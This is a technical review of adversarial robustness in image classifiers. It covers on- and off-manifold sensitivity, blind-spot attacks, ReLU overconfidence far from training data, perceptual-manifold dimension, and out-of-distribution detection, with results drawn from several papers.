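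Once off-manifold noise affects a network less than on-manifold noise does, its robustness is called Bayes-aligned, after the Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each label. These networks are still accurate. With even more regularisation, the effect of on-manifold noise also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. Such networks are excessively robust because they no longer respond enough to the changes that distinguish one kind of object from another.

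All three methods produced this pattern, although none of them uses any information about the manifold. The split of the gradient penalty also predicts this order, since the loss opposes reductions in sensitivity only along the manifold.

Even when random noise has the same effect on and off the manifold, an attacker, who can choose the direction, would do much better off it. Random noise of length $s$ spreads evenly over the 128 directions along the manifold or the 2944 directions off it, so it changes an output with gradient $g$ by about $s\|g_\parallel\|/\sqrt{128}$ or $s\|g_\perp\|/\sqrt{2944}$ respectively. When these are equal, the off-manifold part of the gradient is $\sqrt{2944/128} = 4.8$ times as long as the on-manifold part. The experiment used only random noise, so it shows that an average off-manifold direction becomes safer but not how safe the worst one is.

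### Gradients that resemble the object

The gradient of a class score with respect to the input has one number for each colour channel of each pixel, so we can display it as an image. This image looks like static for an ordinary network but often shows the object for a robust one, a property known as perceptually aligned gradients.

Srinivas and colleagues explain this through the ideal classifier. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of its log-probability for class $i$ is

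$$\nabla_x \log p(i\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x\mid j).$$

With only cats and dogs, the gradient for "cat" simplifies to

$$p(\text{dog}\mid x)\,\big[\nabla_x \log p(x\mid \text{cat}) - \nabla_x \log p(x\mid \text{dog})\big].$$

Each term in the brackets is the direction that makes the image more typical of its class, and these directions are assumed to lie along the manifold. Any background that is equally common in both classes cancels, leaving only the signal, meaning the informative parts of the image. A robust network comes closer to this ideal because training has removed much of the off-manifold part, which looks like static and would otherwise hide the rest.

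The explanation was tested by comparing each network's gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, would change the same image. Similarity was measured with LPIPS, which compares how another neural network responds to the two pictures. For all three methods, similarity rose with regularisation strength up to an intermediate level, then fell. On 64 by 64 ImageNet pictures, it also fell once training was strong enough to damage accuracy.

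A further test placed a fixed letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. Noise on either part takes the image off the manifold, so the difference must come from the letter being irrelevant to the label.

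One weakness of the CIFAR-10 comparison is that it used the sum of the gradients of all ten class scores, although a network's probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same function of the image to every score can change this sum by any amount without changing any prediction. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a similar earlier result, that the gradients of ordinary classifiers can change arbitrarily while loss and accuracy stay the same. Srinivas and colleagues found the same pattern with the gradient of a single class score, but adding such a function would change that gradient too.

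Researchers nevertheless use the gradients of robustly trained models in practice. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses an adversarially trained classifier to guide image generation, and *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses such networks to measure distances between images along the manifold. However, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that more robust models generally give more recognisable gradients to an attacker trying to reconstruct private training data.

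### Deeper dimples or a flatter function

In Shamir and colleagues' less favourable account, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples in the decision boundary. If the boundary passes a distance $\varepsilon$ below a cat image, the dimple there must deepen by about $2\varepsilon$ to include the attacked image, but elsewhere the boundary can stay close to the manifold.

This account also predicts more recognisable gradients. In Shamir and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance to an error was 0.305 off the manifold and 1.87 along it. If the function is roughly linear over these distances, about 3% of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold. Deepening the dimples until the off-manifold distance tripled to about 0.92 would raise this share to about 19%, even if the network's behaviour along the manifold did not change. The three regimes and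 the aligned gradients are therefore compatible with both accounts. Shamir and colleagues' only direct evidence on adversarial training is a picture of two small networks in three dimensions, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially.

If adversarial training only deepens dimples, extending an off-manifold perturbation slightly beyond the perturbation budget should still cause an error. If it flattens the function off the manifold, errors should occur much farther from the data.

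Results on MNIST fit the dimpled manifold model better. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 kept 88% accuracy under the best attack known in early 2019. It kept almost none in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's test at 0.4, where Voronoi training still worked well. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) call the drop on MNIST a "harsh cliff" and consider it more pronounced than on CIFAR-10.

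The two accounts also differ on whether off-manifold protection by itself reduces accuracy. On the dimple account it should, because deeper dimples force the boundary to turn more sharply between neighbouring cats and dogs. On Srinivas and colleagues' account, accuracy should not fall until sensitivity along the manifold falls too, and in their experiment the steep drop in accuracy did come at that point.

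*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) suggests that protecting a model off the manifold lowers its accuracy on unmodified images. Its method, TART, adjusts the perturbation budget for each image according to how much of the perturbation lies in the tangent space, and so avoids training on images far off the manifold. Training this way improved accuracy on unmodified images. But TART also changes the size of the perturbations, and smaller perturbations could raise accuracy by themselves.

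A purely local change would also leave the rest of the input space mostly unchanged, but Salvatore and colleagues found that more robust networks assign each class a lower-dimensional set of inputs. Adversarial training probably does more than deepen the dimples in the decision boundary near the data, but the sharp drop in robustness on MNIST suggests that much of its protection can end close to the perturbation budget used in training.

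### Valid images without protection

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested whether adversarial training also protects networks on valid images unlike the training images. They measured each test image's distance from its five nearest training images, using a network's internal features instead of pixels. Then they attacked the test images that adversarially trained networks had classified correctly.

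Attacks succeeded more often on images farther from the training data. Overall, they succeeded on 6.4% of images for Fashion-MNIST, 9.7% for MNIST and 37.9% for CIFAR-10. Distance may not be the cause, because an unusual image may also be hard to classify and lie close to the true boundary between two classes.

In their second experiment, they multiplied each pixel's difference from mid-grey by a constant $\alpha$ and added a constant $\beta$, which lowers the contrast and turns the black background grey. People can still read the digits easily, and the network still classified them well. They reduced the attack budget in proportion to the contrast. The table gives their MNIST results, the brightness of the background (0 is black and 1 is white) and the brightest level an attacker could raise it to.

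| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Accuracy without attack | Background | Budget | Brightest reachable background | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
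| 0.8 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

A change to the images that has no effect on ordinary accuracy can remove nearly all of the protection that adversarial training provides. Zhang and colleagues call such images blind spots and attribute them to gaps in the training data, but by their measure the altered images are hardly any farther from the training data than the originals.

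The last two columns of the table suggest a more specific cause. Since MNIST backgrounds are black, a network can resist a perturbation budget of 0.3 by filtering out pixel values below about 0.3. This defence fails once the attacker can make the background brighter than that, and in every row attack success rises with the maximum background brightness the attacker can reach. If this is right, the network's robustness depended on the exact brightness of its training images and was narrower than a general resistance to small changes.

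The protection was also fragile on Fashion-MNIST, even though its images have more shades of grey. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.05$, attack success rose from 6.4% to 56% while ordinary accuracy stayed at 86%. Zhang and colleagues also found blind spots in networks trained to have provable guarantees, because such training can optimise the guarantee only at the training images. They did not rescale CIFAR-10 images, but they argue that about half of the test images are already in blind spots.

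### Errors along the manifold

The level on-manifold sensitivity that Srinivas and colleagues observed also means that errors along the manifold may remain. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) looked for these errors with a generator, as Stutz and colleagues had done for smaller images. Their latent attack changes the generator's code for an image but not the class label given to the generator. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks trained in different ways. The pixel attack has an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

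| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Adversarial, pixels | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Adversarial, latent | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| Adversarial, both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Training against only pixel attacks or only on-manifold attacks gave little or no protection against the other kind. Training against both kept nearly all of the protection against pixel attacks, so the two goals hardly conflict. On ImageNet, training against both also raised accuracy on unattacked images to 77.96%, compared with 74.72% for ordinary training. This fits Stutz and colleagues' view that on-manifold errors are generalisation errors.

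The 8.51% and 50.18% figures are not directly comparable because a small change in the code can move an image far in pixel space. The generated image may also be unrealistic or no longer show an object of its class, in which case the network's prediction is not clearly an error.

Xiao and colleagues therefore also used attacks with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, restricted to some of the principal components of the training images. They count the components with the most variance as on-manifold. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 12% accuracy when the attack used the top 500 components and 22% when it used the bottom 500. For an adversarially trained network, attacks on the top or bottom 1,000 components gave accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43%. They conclude that the network is again more vulnerable along the top components, but the sentence with these figures assigns the lower accuracy to the bottom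 components. High-variance components also only roughly approximate the tangent space of a curved manifold.

One theoretical model shows why adversarial training might neglect the manifold. Each class follows a normal distribution, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood. A deviation $a$ from the class mean along a direction with variance $\lambda$ adds $a^2/(2\lambda)$ to the loss. A deviation of 0.1 adds 0.005 if the variance is 1, but 0.5 if the variance is 0.01. An attacker with a fixed budget therefore concentrates on low-variance directions.

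In a slightly simplified version of the problem, adversarial training multiplies the variance that the model learns for each direction by

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{C\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{C\lambda}+\frac14},$$

where the constant $C$ gets smaller as the budget grows. With $C = 10$, the factor is 1.19 for a variance of 1 and 13.7 for a variance of 0.01. The classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its learned variance, so training nearly eliminates the weight on the low-variance direction and leaves the other almost unchanged. This is the same selective effect as in the weak and Bayes-aligned regimes. Whether it counts as a success or as neglect depends on which errors one wants to remove.

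### Weight decay on the same task

Weight decay takes much less compute than adversarial training because it needs no attack during training. Galloway and colleagues compared the two on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. They used the fast gradient sign method with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25. On a linear model, this method is the strongest possible attack within that budget.

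| Training | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 99% |
| $L_2$ weight decay | 4% | 59% |
| Adversarial | about 4% | about 29% |

The ordinary result comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. The weight-decay model in the table started with weights equal to the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7. With random initial weights and a stronger penalty, the error under attack was 64%.

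For the same loss of ordinary accuracy, adversarial training protected the model about twice as well as weight decay against the attack it had trained on. But it did so by removing small weights, as $L_\infty$ adversarial training tends to do, and concentrating the rest on a few pixels. A second attack could then defeat the model by turning white roughly 20 pixels with the most extreme weights. The model with weight decay lost accuracy slowly under both attacks.

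Galloway and colleagues explain the difference by writing the loss for a correctly classified image as $\log(1+e^{-\|w\|d})$, where $w$ is the weight vector and $d$ is the image's distance from the boundary. Weight decay changes the scale $\|w\|$. $L_2$ adversarial training replaces $d$ with $d-\varepsilon$, as if every image were $\varepsilon$ closer to the boundary.

When $\|w\|=20$, an image at distance 0.2 from the boundary affects the boundary's position millions of times as strongly as an image at distance 1. If weight decay reduces $\|w\|$ to 2, the nearer image's effect is only about three times as strong as the farther one's. The boundary then depends on all the images and lies roughly halfway between the average 3 and the average 7. The weights are close to zero near the image border, where both averages are black.

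With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, adversarial training instead moves the two images to $-0.05$ and 0.75, so the nearer one now counts as an error. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than most of the distances, nearly every image counts as an error and training becomes unstable.

Galloway and colleagues trained a small network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with and without weight decay. Adding weight decay usually raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks by 3 to 6 percentage points for perturbation budgets below 16/255.

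They also report that the small network with both methods kept 63.1% accuracy when they randomly swapped 26% of the pixel values, against 31.7% for the network Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of weight decay, because the small network had a different architecture and only 0.4% as many parameters.

### Steering the attack towards the manifold

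In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) penalise attacks that go too far off the manifold during training. They focus on datasets in which some classes have very few images. They argue that attacks on these rare classes drift into regions that no real image occupies, so training fits the boundary to the wrong places.

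Their attack during training maximises

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, d_y\big(\phi(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\phi$ gives the network's features just before its final layer. A generator for each class produces typical features, and $d_y$ is the squared distance to the nearest features that the generator for class $y$ can produce. The budget in pixel space stays the same. A separate geometric term pushes the final layer's weight vectors for different classes towards equal angles, so that common classes do not crowd out rare ones.

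The experiments tested the method on a version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class has 100 times as many images as its rarest. The robust accuracies below were measured against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that are not restricted to the data manifold.

| Training | No attack | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 56.1% | 25.9% | 12.1% |
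| With manifold penalty | 56.3% | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| With geometric term | 56.5% | 28.6% | 14.9% |
| Full method | 62.3% | 34.6% | 20.0% |

On similarly unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the full method reached 55.1% and 26.4% robust accuracy, against 52.6% and 22.8% for the best earlier method tested. On CIFAR-100, the manifold penalty alone accounts for less than half of the gain, adding 1.7 points overall and 3.7 for rare classes. The separate gains from the two components sum to 4.4 points, but using both adds 8.7, and the paper does not explain why.

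It is also unclear how closely the penalty follows a manifold. In Xian and colleagues' formula, the generator's training objective compares the output for a random code with the features of an independently chosen image of the class. The class's average feature vector then minimises the average squared difference, whatever the random code. If their implementation follows the formula, the penalty only keeps attacked images close to the centre of their class.

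## Sampling what models do far from the data

The experiments on robustly trained models mostly used inputs close to photographs. For inputs far from any photograph, a short proof partly establishes how the most common kind of network behaves.

### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident if we multiply almost any input by a large enough number. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input through unchanged otherwise. As long as the set of active neurons stays the same, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula.

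Now start at the origin and follow the ray $\alpha x$ as $\alpha$ increases. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score for class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants of that region. If class $k$ has the largest $v_k\cdot x$, its lead over another class $l$ is $\alpha(v_k-v_l)\cdot x + a_k - a_l$, which grows without limit. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives class $k$ the probability

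$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne k} e^{-\alpha (v_k-v_l)\cdot x \,-\, a_k + a_l}},$$

and this tends to 1. The proof requires that no two classes have the same $v$ in the region, which Hein and colleagues expect to hold for practically any trained network.

In the two-weight classifier, weights of $(2, 0.4)$ give the point $(0, 1)$ an output of 0.4, which the logistic function turns into a confidence of 60%. The confidence rises to 98% at $(0, 10)$ and almost 100% at $(0, 100)$. With weights of $(2, 4)$, it is already 98% at $(0, 1)$. Weight decay and adversarial training shrink the vertical weight and so push the confident region farther out, but with any nonzero vertical weight, confidence still approaches 100% far enough out. The theorem holds for any training method, so it also covers robustly trained ReLU networks. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence,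 doesn't help either, because the top score's lead over the others still grows without limit.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test how far they had to go in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. They then reduced any pixel values above the maximum to the maximum, which at a factor of 8.1 makes about 88% of pixels fully bright. On each of four datasets, the network was more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the resulting images, even though all the networks had weight decay.

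Some other classifiers do not have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}$, one for each training input $x_i$. Far from all the training inputs, every term is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$.

### Fooling images

Confident errors on images within the valid pixel range were already known by then. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that ImageNet and MNIST networks would label with high confidence. They used gradient ascent and evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter images at random and keep the ones that score best. Both methods produced images that people could not recognise but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence, such as white static labelled as a lion. Nguyen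 and colleagues called these fooling images.

This kind of search proves that such images exist but does not measure how much of the input space they fill. If they were rare, isolated points, a developer might reasonably ignore them.

### The size of the confident regions

Salvatore and colleagues set out to measure these regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all valid images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence:

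$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

To draw a sample from it, they start from an image of random pixel values and use gradient ascent until the confidence exceeds 90%. The ascent works like the attack in adversarial training, but it raises $\log p(c\mid x)$ and is limited only by the valid range of pixel values.

Salvatore and colleagues then estimated the dimension of up to a million such samples, using both the participation ratio and TwoNN. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and TwoNN gave at least 500. For real photographs of a single class, the two estimates are about 10 and 20. They call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently assigns to a class exponentially many images that no person would put there.

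Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network's output is continuous. If the network is more than 90% confident about one image, it is also more than 90% confident about every image close enough to that one. The estimates are therefore better read as describing how evenly the samples spread over the available directions.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy went with lower dimension by both measures. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, averaged over classes, and a TwoNN estimate of about 150. Individual classes varied a lot, and only the lowest-dimensional ones gave samples a person could recognise. The table shows four of the networks.

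| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Noise |
| 60.04% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Recognisable for these classes |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Recognisable for these classes |

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on ImageNet with a threshold of 80%. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. They included only networks with at least 70% ordinary accuracy so that poor classifiers would not distort the comparison. Dimension again fell as robust accuracy rose, and samples from the more robust networks showed textures and parts of objects.

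They also tested CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and has no fixed list of classes. Here the perceptual manifold is the set of images whose similarity to a given caption is at least 0.6, out of a maximum of 1. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was over 135,000. A caption of random letters gave practically the same result, and all the samples looked like noise. Photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 to a simple caption that describes them, and noise reaches 0.25. The threshold therefore excludes typical photographs of the object, and the samples come from a set of images that would hardly ever occur in use.

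### Distance from noise to a class

High dimension could explain why adversarial examples are so close to ordinary images. Two random points in the unit cube differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 per coordinate, which adds up to 512 over 3,072 coordinates. Suppose a flat region extends without limit in $d$ directions. Its nearest point matches the random point in all of these directions, so only the other $3{,}072-d$ contribute, and the average squared distance is

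$$\frac{3072-d}{6}.$$

This is 509 for $d=20$ but only 2 for $d=3{,}060$. Salvatore and colleagues derive a version for ellipsoids, with an extra term for regions that end before they reach the random point.

The measured distances followed the same pattern. Gradient ascent from random noise covered a squared distance of about 600 to reach the lowest-dimensional perceptual manifolds and close to zero to reach the highest-dimensional ones. These figures are upper bounds because gradient ascent may not take the shortest route. Distances from photographs of other classes were slightly smaller and correlated strongly with those from noise.

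### Whether low dimension causes robustness

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness requires low-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Distance does depend on dimension in their toy model, but the evidence from real networks is a correlation. The 18 networks differ in architecture, loss function and training data as well as in robustness, and nobody changed the dimension while holding the rest fixed. The sample also leaves out networks whose gradients are hard to follow, and two of the networks are each missing one class because gradient ascent never reached 90% confidence in it.

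A fixed threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach. On test images that they classify correctly, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are often at least 95% confident, whereas robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident. Halving all of a network's scores would shrink its 90% region but leave its labels, and therefore its robust accuracy, unchanged. With two classes, for example, an image would need 98.8% confidence before the halving to keep 90% afterwards. Part of the correlation may therefore come from robust networks' lower confidence.

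The sampling method could produce some of it too. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12 in every direction, or 256 in total, and a participation ratio of 3,072. If the ascent moves each noise image only slightly, the samples remain almost pure noise and keep nearly that ratio. In a robust network the gradients are smaller and the ascent has to go farther. Suppose this adds a variance of 50 along one direction and changes nothing else. The participation ratio falls to

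$$\frac{(256+50)^2}{3071/144 + (50+1/12)^2} \approx 37,$$

although the samples spread as widely as before in the other 3,071 directions. A low participation ratio is therefore weak evidence that a region is thin. The fall in the TwoNN estimates is some support for a real change, but the spectra are less encouraging. Even the most robust networks lacked the many directions of almost zero variance that photographs have, and their main directions of variation matched those of photographs barely better than chance.

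The distances also raise a doubt about the link to adversarial examples. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most about 3 on CIFAR-10. Attacks within that budget still succeed on many images against the most robust networks, even though gradient ascent had to cover a squared distance in the hundreds to reach regions where these networks are 90% confident. An attack only has to make a wrong label the most probable, and it probably does so where the networks are much less than 90% confident.

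An earlier study with two of the same authors, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite relationship for a different kind of robustness. It searched random flat slices of the input space through a photograph for images that the network would assign to another class. Two flat sets in $D$ dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least $D$, so if slices need about $d^*$ dimensions before the search reliably reaches 50% confidence, the class region has an effective dimension of about $D-d^*$.

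On CIFAR-10 this dimension was more than 3,000 for every class, which agrees with the later result. But networks that were more robust to random noise and common image corruptions had higher-dimensional regions, as did wider networks and those with more training data. Averaging the outputs of several networks was the only improvement tested in the earlier study that lowered the dimension. The two studies used different thresholds and measures, and only the later one looked at adversarial robustness, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together, though, they do not support the general claim that more robust networks have smaller confident regions.

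### Confident regions between photographs

Models can be sampled between photographs of different objects as well as in noise, as Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) did in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*. For example, their algorithm repeatedly moves an image of a goose towards an image of a terrier, but first removes the part of each move that lies along the gradient of the loss for "goose". The remaining move hardly changes the network's confidence, and a small correction after each step makes up for any drop in confidence.

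With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result looks almost exactly like the terrier, yet the network still labels it a goose with high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets each. The network's average confidence in the original class was 0.96 along the straight lines from each original to its five end images. They then took triangles with the original image at one corner and two of its end images at the others, and averaged this confidence over each triangle.

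| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S (a vision transformer) | 0.68 | 0.59 |

For ResNet-50, adversarial training thus enlarged the confident region in this part of the space, well beyond the training budget of 4/255. For the transformer, it lowered the average confidence. The triangles are not identical, because the algorithm stopped somewhat farther from the target images on the robust networks. Even so, the ResNet-50 result is hard to reconcile with a general shrinking of the confident regions. Adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its answer constant around each photograph, and nothing in the method makes the answer change where the object changes.

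### Penalising confidence on noise

Developers can also train directly on inputs far from the data. Hein and colleagues add a term to the loss that punishes confidence on noise images $z$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i,y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, as in adversarial training, but it starts from noise and searches nearby for the input that gives the most confident prediction. The attack had a budget of 0.3. A simpler version without the attack was also tested. Half of the noise images were training photographs with their pixels shuffled, half were uniform noise, and both kinds were blurred.

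The table gives the average confidence in the most probable class for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, it cannot fall below 0.100.

| Test images | Ordinary | Noise penalty | Noise penalty with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Attacked noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
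| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet, similar classes removed | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |

Both penalties solved the problem for the noise used in training, without raising the test error. The simple penalty failed as soon as an attacker could adjust the noise. Models fail in the same way when developers train them on random perturbations of photographs instead of worst-case ones.

The effect extended to house numbers, which neither penalty had used, but not to the other three sets of photographs. In the other direction, the penalty with attack cut the confidence of a network trained on house numbers from 0.722 to 0.148 on classrooms and from 0.732 to 0.435 on CIFAR-10. For a network trained on handwritten digits, confidence fell from 0.654 to 0.239 on pictures of clothes but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters. Training on noise therefore seems to help mainly with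 images that look very different from the training data. The penalty changed almost nothing on inputs such as unfamiliar animals, which a deployed classifier is more likely to receive than static.

There was also some effect close to the data. On CIFAR-10 images that an attacker had altered by up to 0.1 per value, average confidence fell from 1.000 to 0.633, although training had included no altered photographs. The drop was not enough to be useful for detection, since confidence still separated altered images from ordinary ones barely better than chance.

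The theorem still holds farther out. The factor by which Hein and colleagues had to multiply noise to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and to $3\times10^{15}$ for MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. The improvement was more consistent within the valid pixel range, which is what matters for images. Among scaled noise images clipped to that range, the share with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, and from 99.8% to zero for CIFAR-100.

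### Unrelated photographs and guarantees

Outlier exposure replaces the noise with a large, varied collection of unrelated photographs and trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on them. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) counts it among the best-performing methods for detecting unfamiliar images. Unrelated photographs share edges, textures and lighting with the training images, so the network cannot tell them apart just by detecting noise.

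Low confidence on a collection of examples is no guarantee for other inputs. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) obtains one by combining the classifier with two density models, one for the training images ("in") and one for everything else ("out"). If both kinds are equally common beforehand, the probability of class $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{in})\,p(x\mid\text{in}) + \frac1K\,p(x\mid\text{out})}{p(x\mid\text{in})+p(x\mid\text{out})}.$$

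Suppose the classifier alone assigns probability 1 to one class, but the "out" density at $x$ is 1,000 times the "in" density. With ten classes, the combined confidence is $(1+100)/1001$, or about 10%. The density models are simple enough to prove how they behave far from the data. If the "in" density falls off faster than the "out" density, the combined confidence must approach $1/K$, however confident the ReLU network becomes.

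*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) instead proves an upper limit on the network's confidence in a small neighbourhood of each unfamiliar image. The guarantees also held on datasets not used in training, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly fell. Certifying robustness for familiar images usually reduces accuracy much more. This difference makes sense because a network can be unsure about unrelated images without losing its ability to tell cats from dogs. The 2021 method combines the two kinds of guarantee by limiting confidence around each unfamiliar image and preventing it from growing far from the data.

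### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If adversarial training made networks less confident about everything except their training classes, it should help them detect unfamiliar images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, including adversarial training with a range of perturbation budgets. They tested each network on eight sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from photographs of objects similar to the ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns. For each network they used 21 detectors, which use the network's outputs or internal features to score how familiar an image is.

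The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Budget in adversarial training | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 89% |
| $L_2$, 0.25 | 74.2% | 88% |
| $L_2$, 1 | 70.5% | 86% |
| $L_2$, 5 | 56.2% | 74% |
| $L_\infty$, 1/255 | 72.1% | 86% |
| $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 63.9% | 80% |
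| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 54.6% | 71% |

Small budgets made little difference, but large ones made detection clearly worse. The loss of accuracy does not fully explain this. Krumpl and colleagues scored the detectors separately on familiar images that the networks had classified correctly and on those they had misclassified, and detection in both groups got worse as accuracy fell.

This is compatible with smaller confident regions, because detection depends on the difference between a network's responses to familiar and unfamiliar images. A network that is 99% confident about familiar images and 80% confident about unfamiliar ones separates them more easily than one that is 65% and 60% confident. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training compresses the differences between class scores. Detectors that rely on the network's confidence worsened most, while those that measure distances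 between internal features worsened less. Some of the information about familiarity therefore remains in the network but is no longer reflected in its confidence.

Some other regularisers had a similar effect without lowering accuracy. MixUp and CutMix train on blends of two images with blended labels. They raised ImageNet accuracy to 77.6% and 78.6%, against 76.2% for the original training method, but their average AUROC was only 84% and 80%. Krumpl and colleagues found that such methods compress the network's features, so the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

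These tests involved no attacker. An attacker can fool a detector by making a familiar image seem unfamiliar or an unfamiliar one seem familiar. Standard adversarial training protects only the labels of familiar images. *HALO* (2025) shows this limitation in a small network trained to separate two classes and a set of outliers in a plane. The regions are far enough apart for a perfectly robust solution to exist, but training against attacks on the two classes alone does not produce it. The paper concludes that training must also include attacks on the outliers. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) similarly argues that adversarially trained CIFAR classifiers remain weak detectors under attack because their training never included unfamiliar images.

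*RODEO* (2025) generates outliers to suit the familiar data instead of relying on a fixed collection, and reports far better detection under strong attacks than earlier methods. The choice of outliers probably matters as much as the attack, since training on noise did little to help CIFAR-10 networks with CIFAR-100 images.

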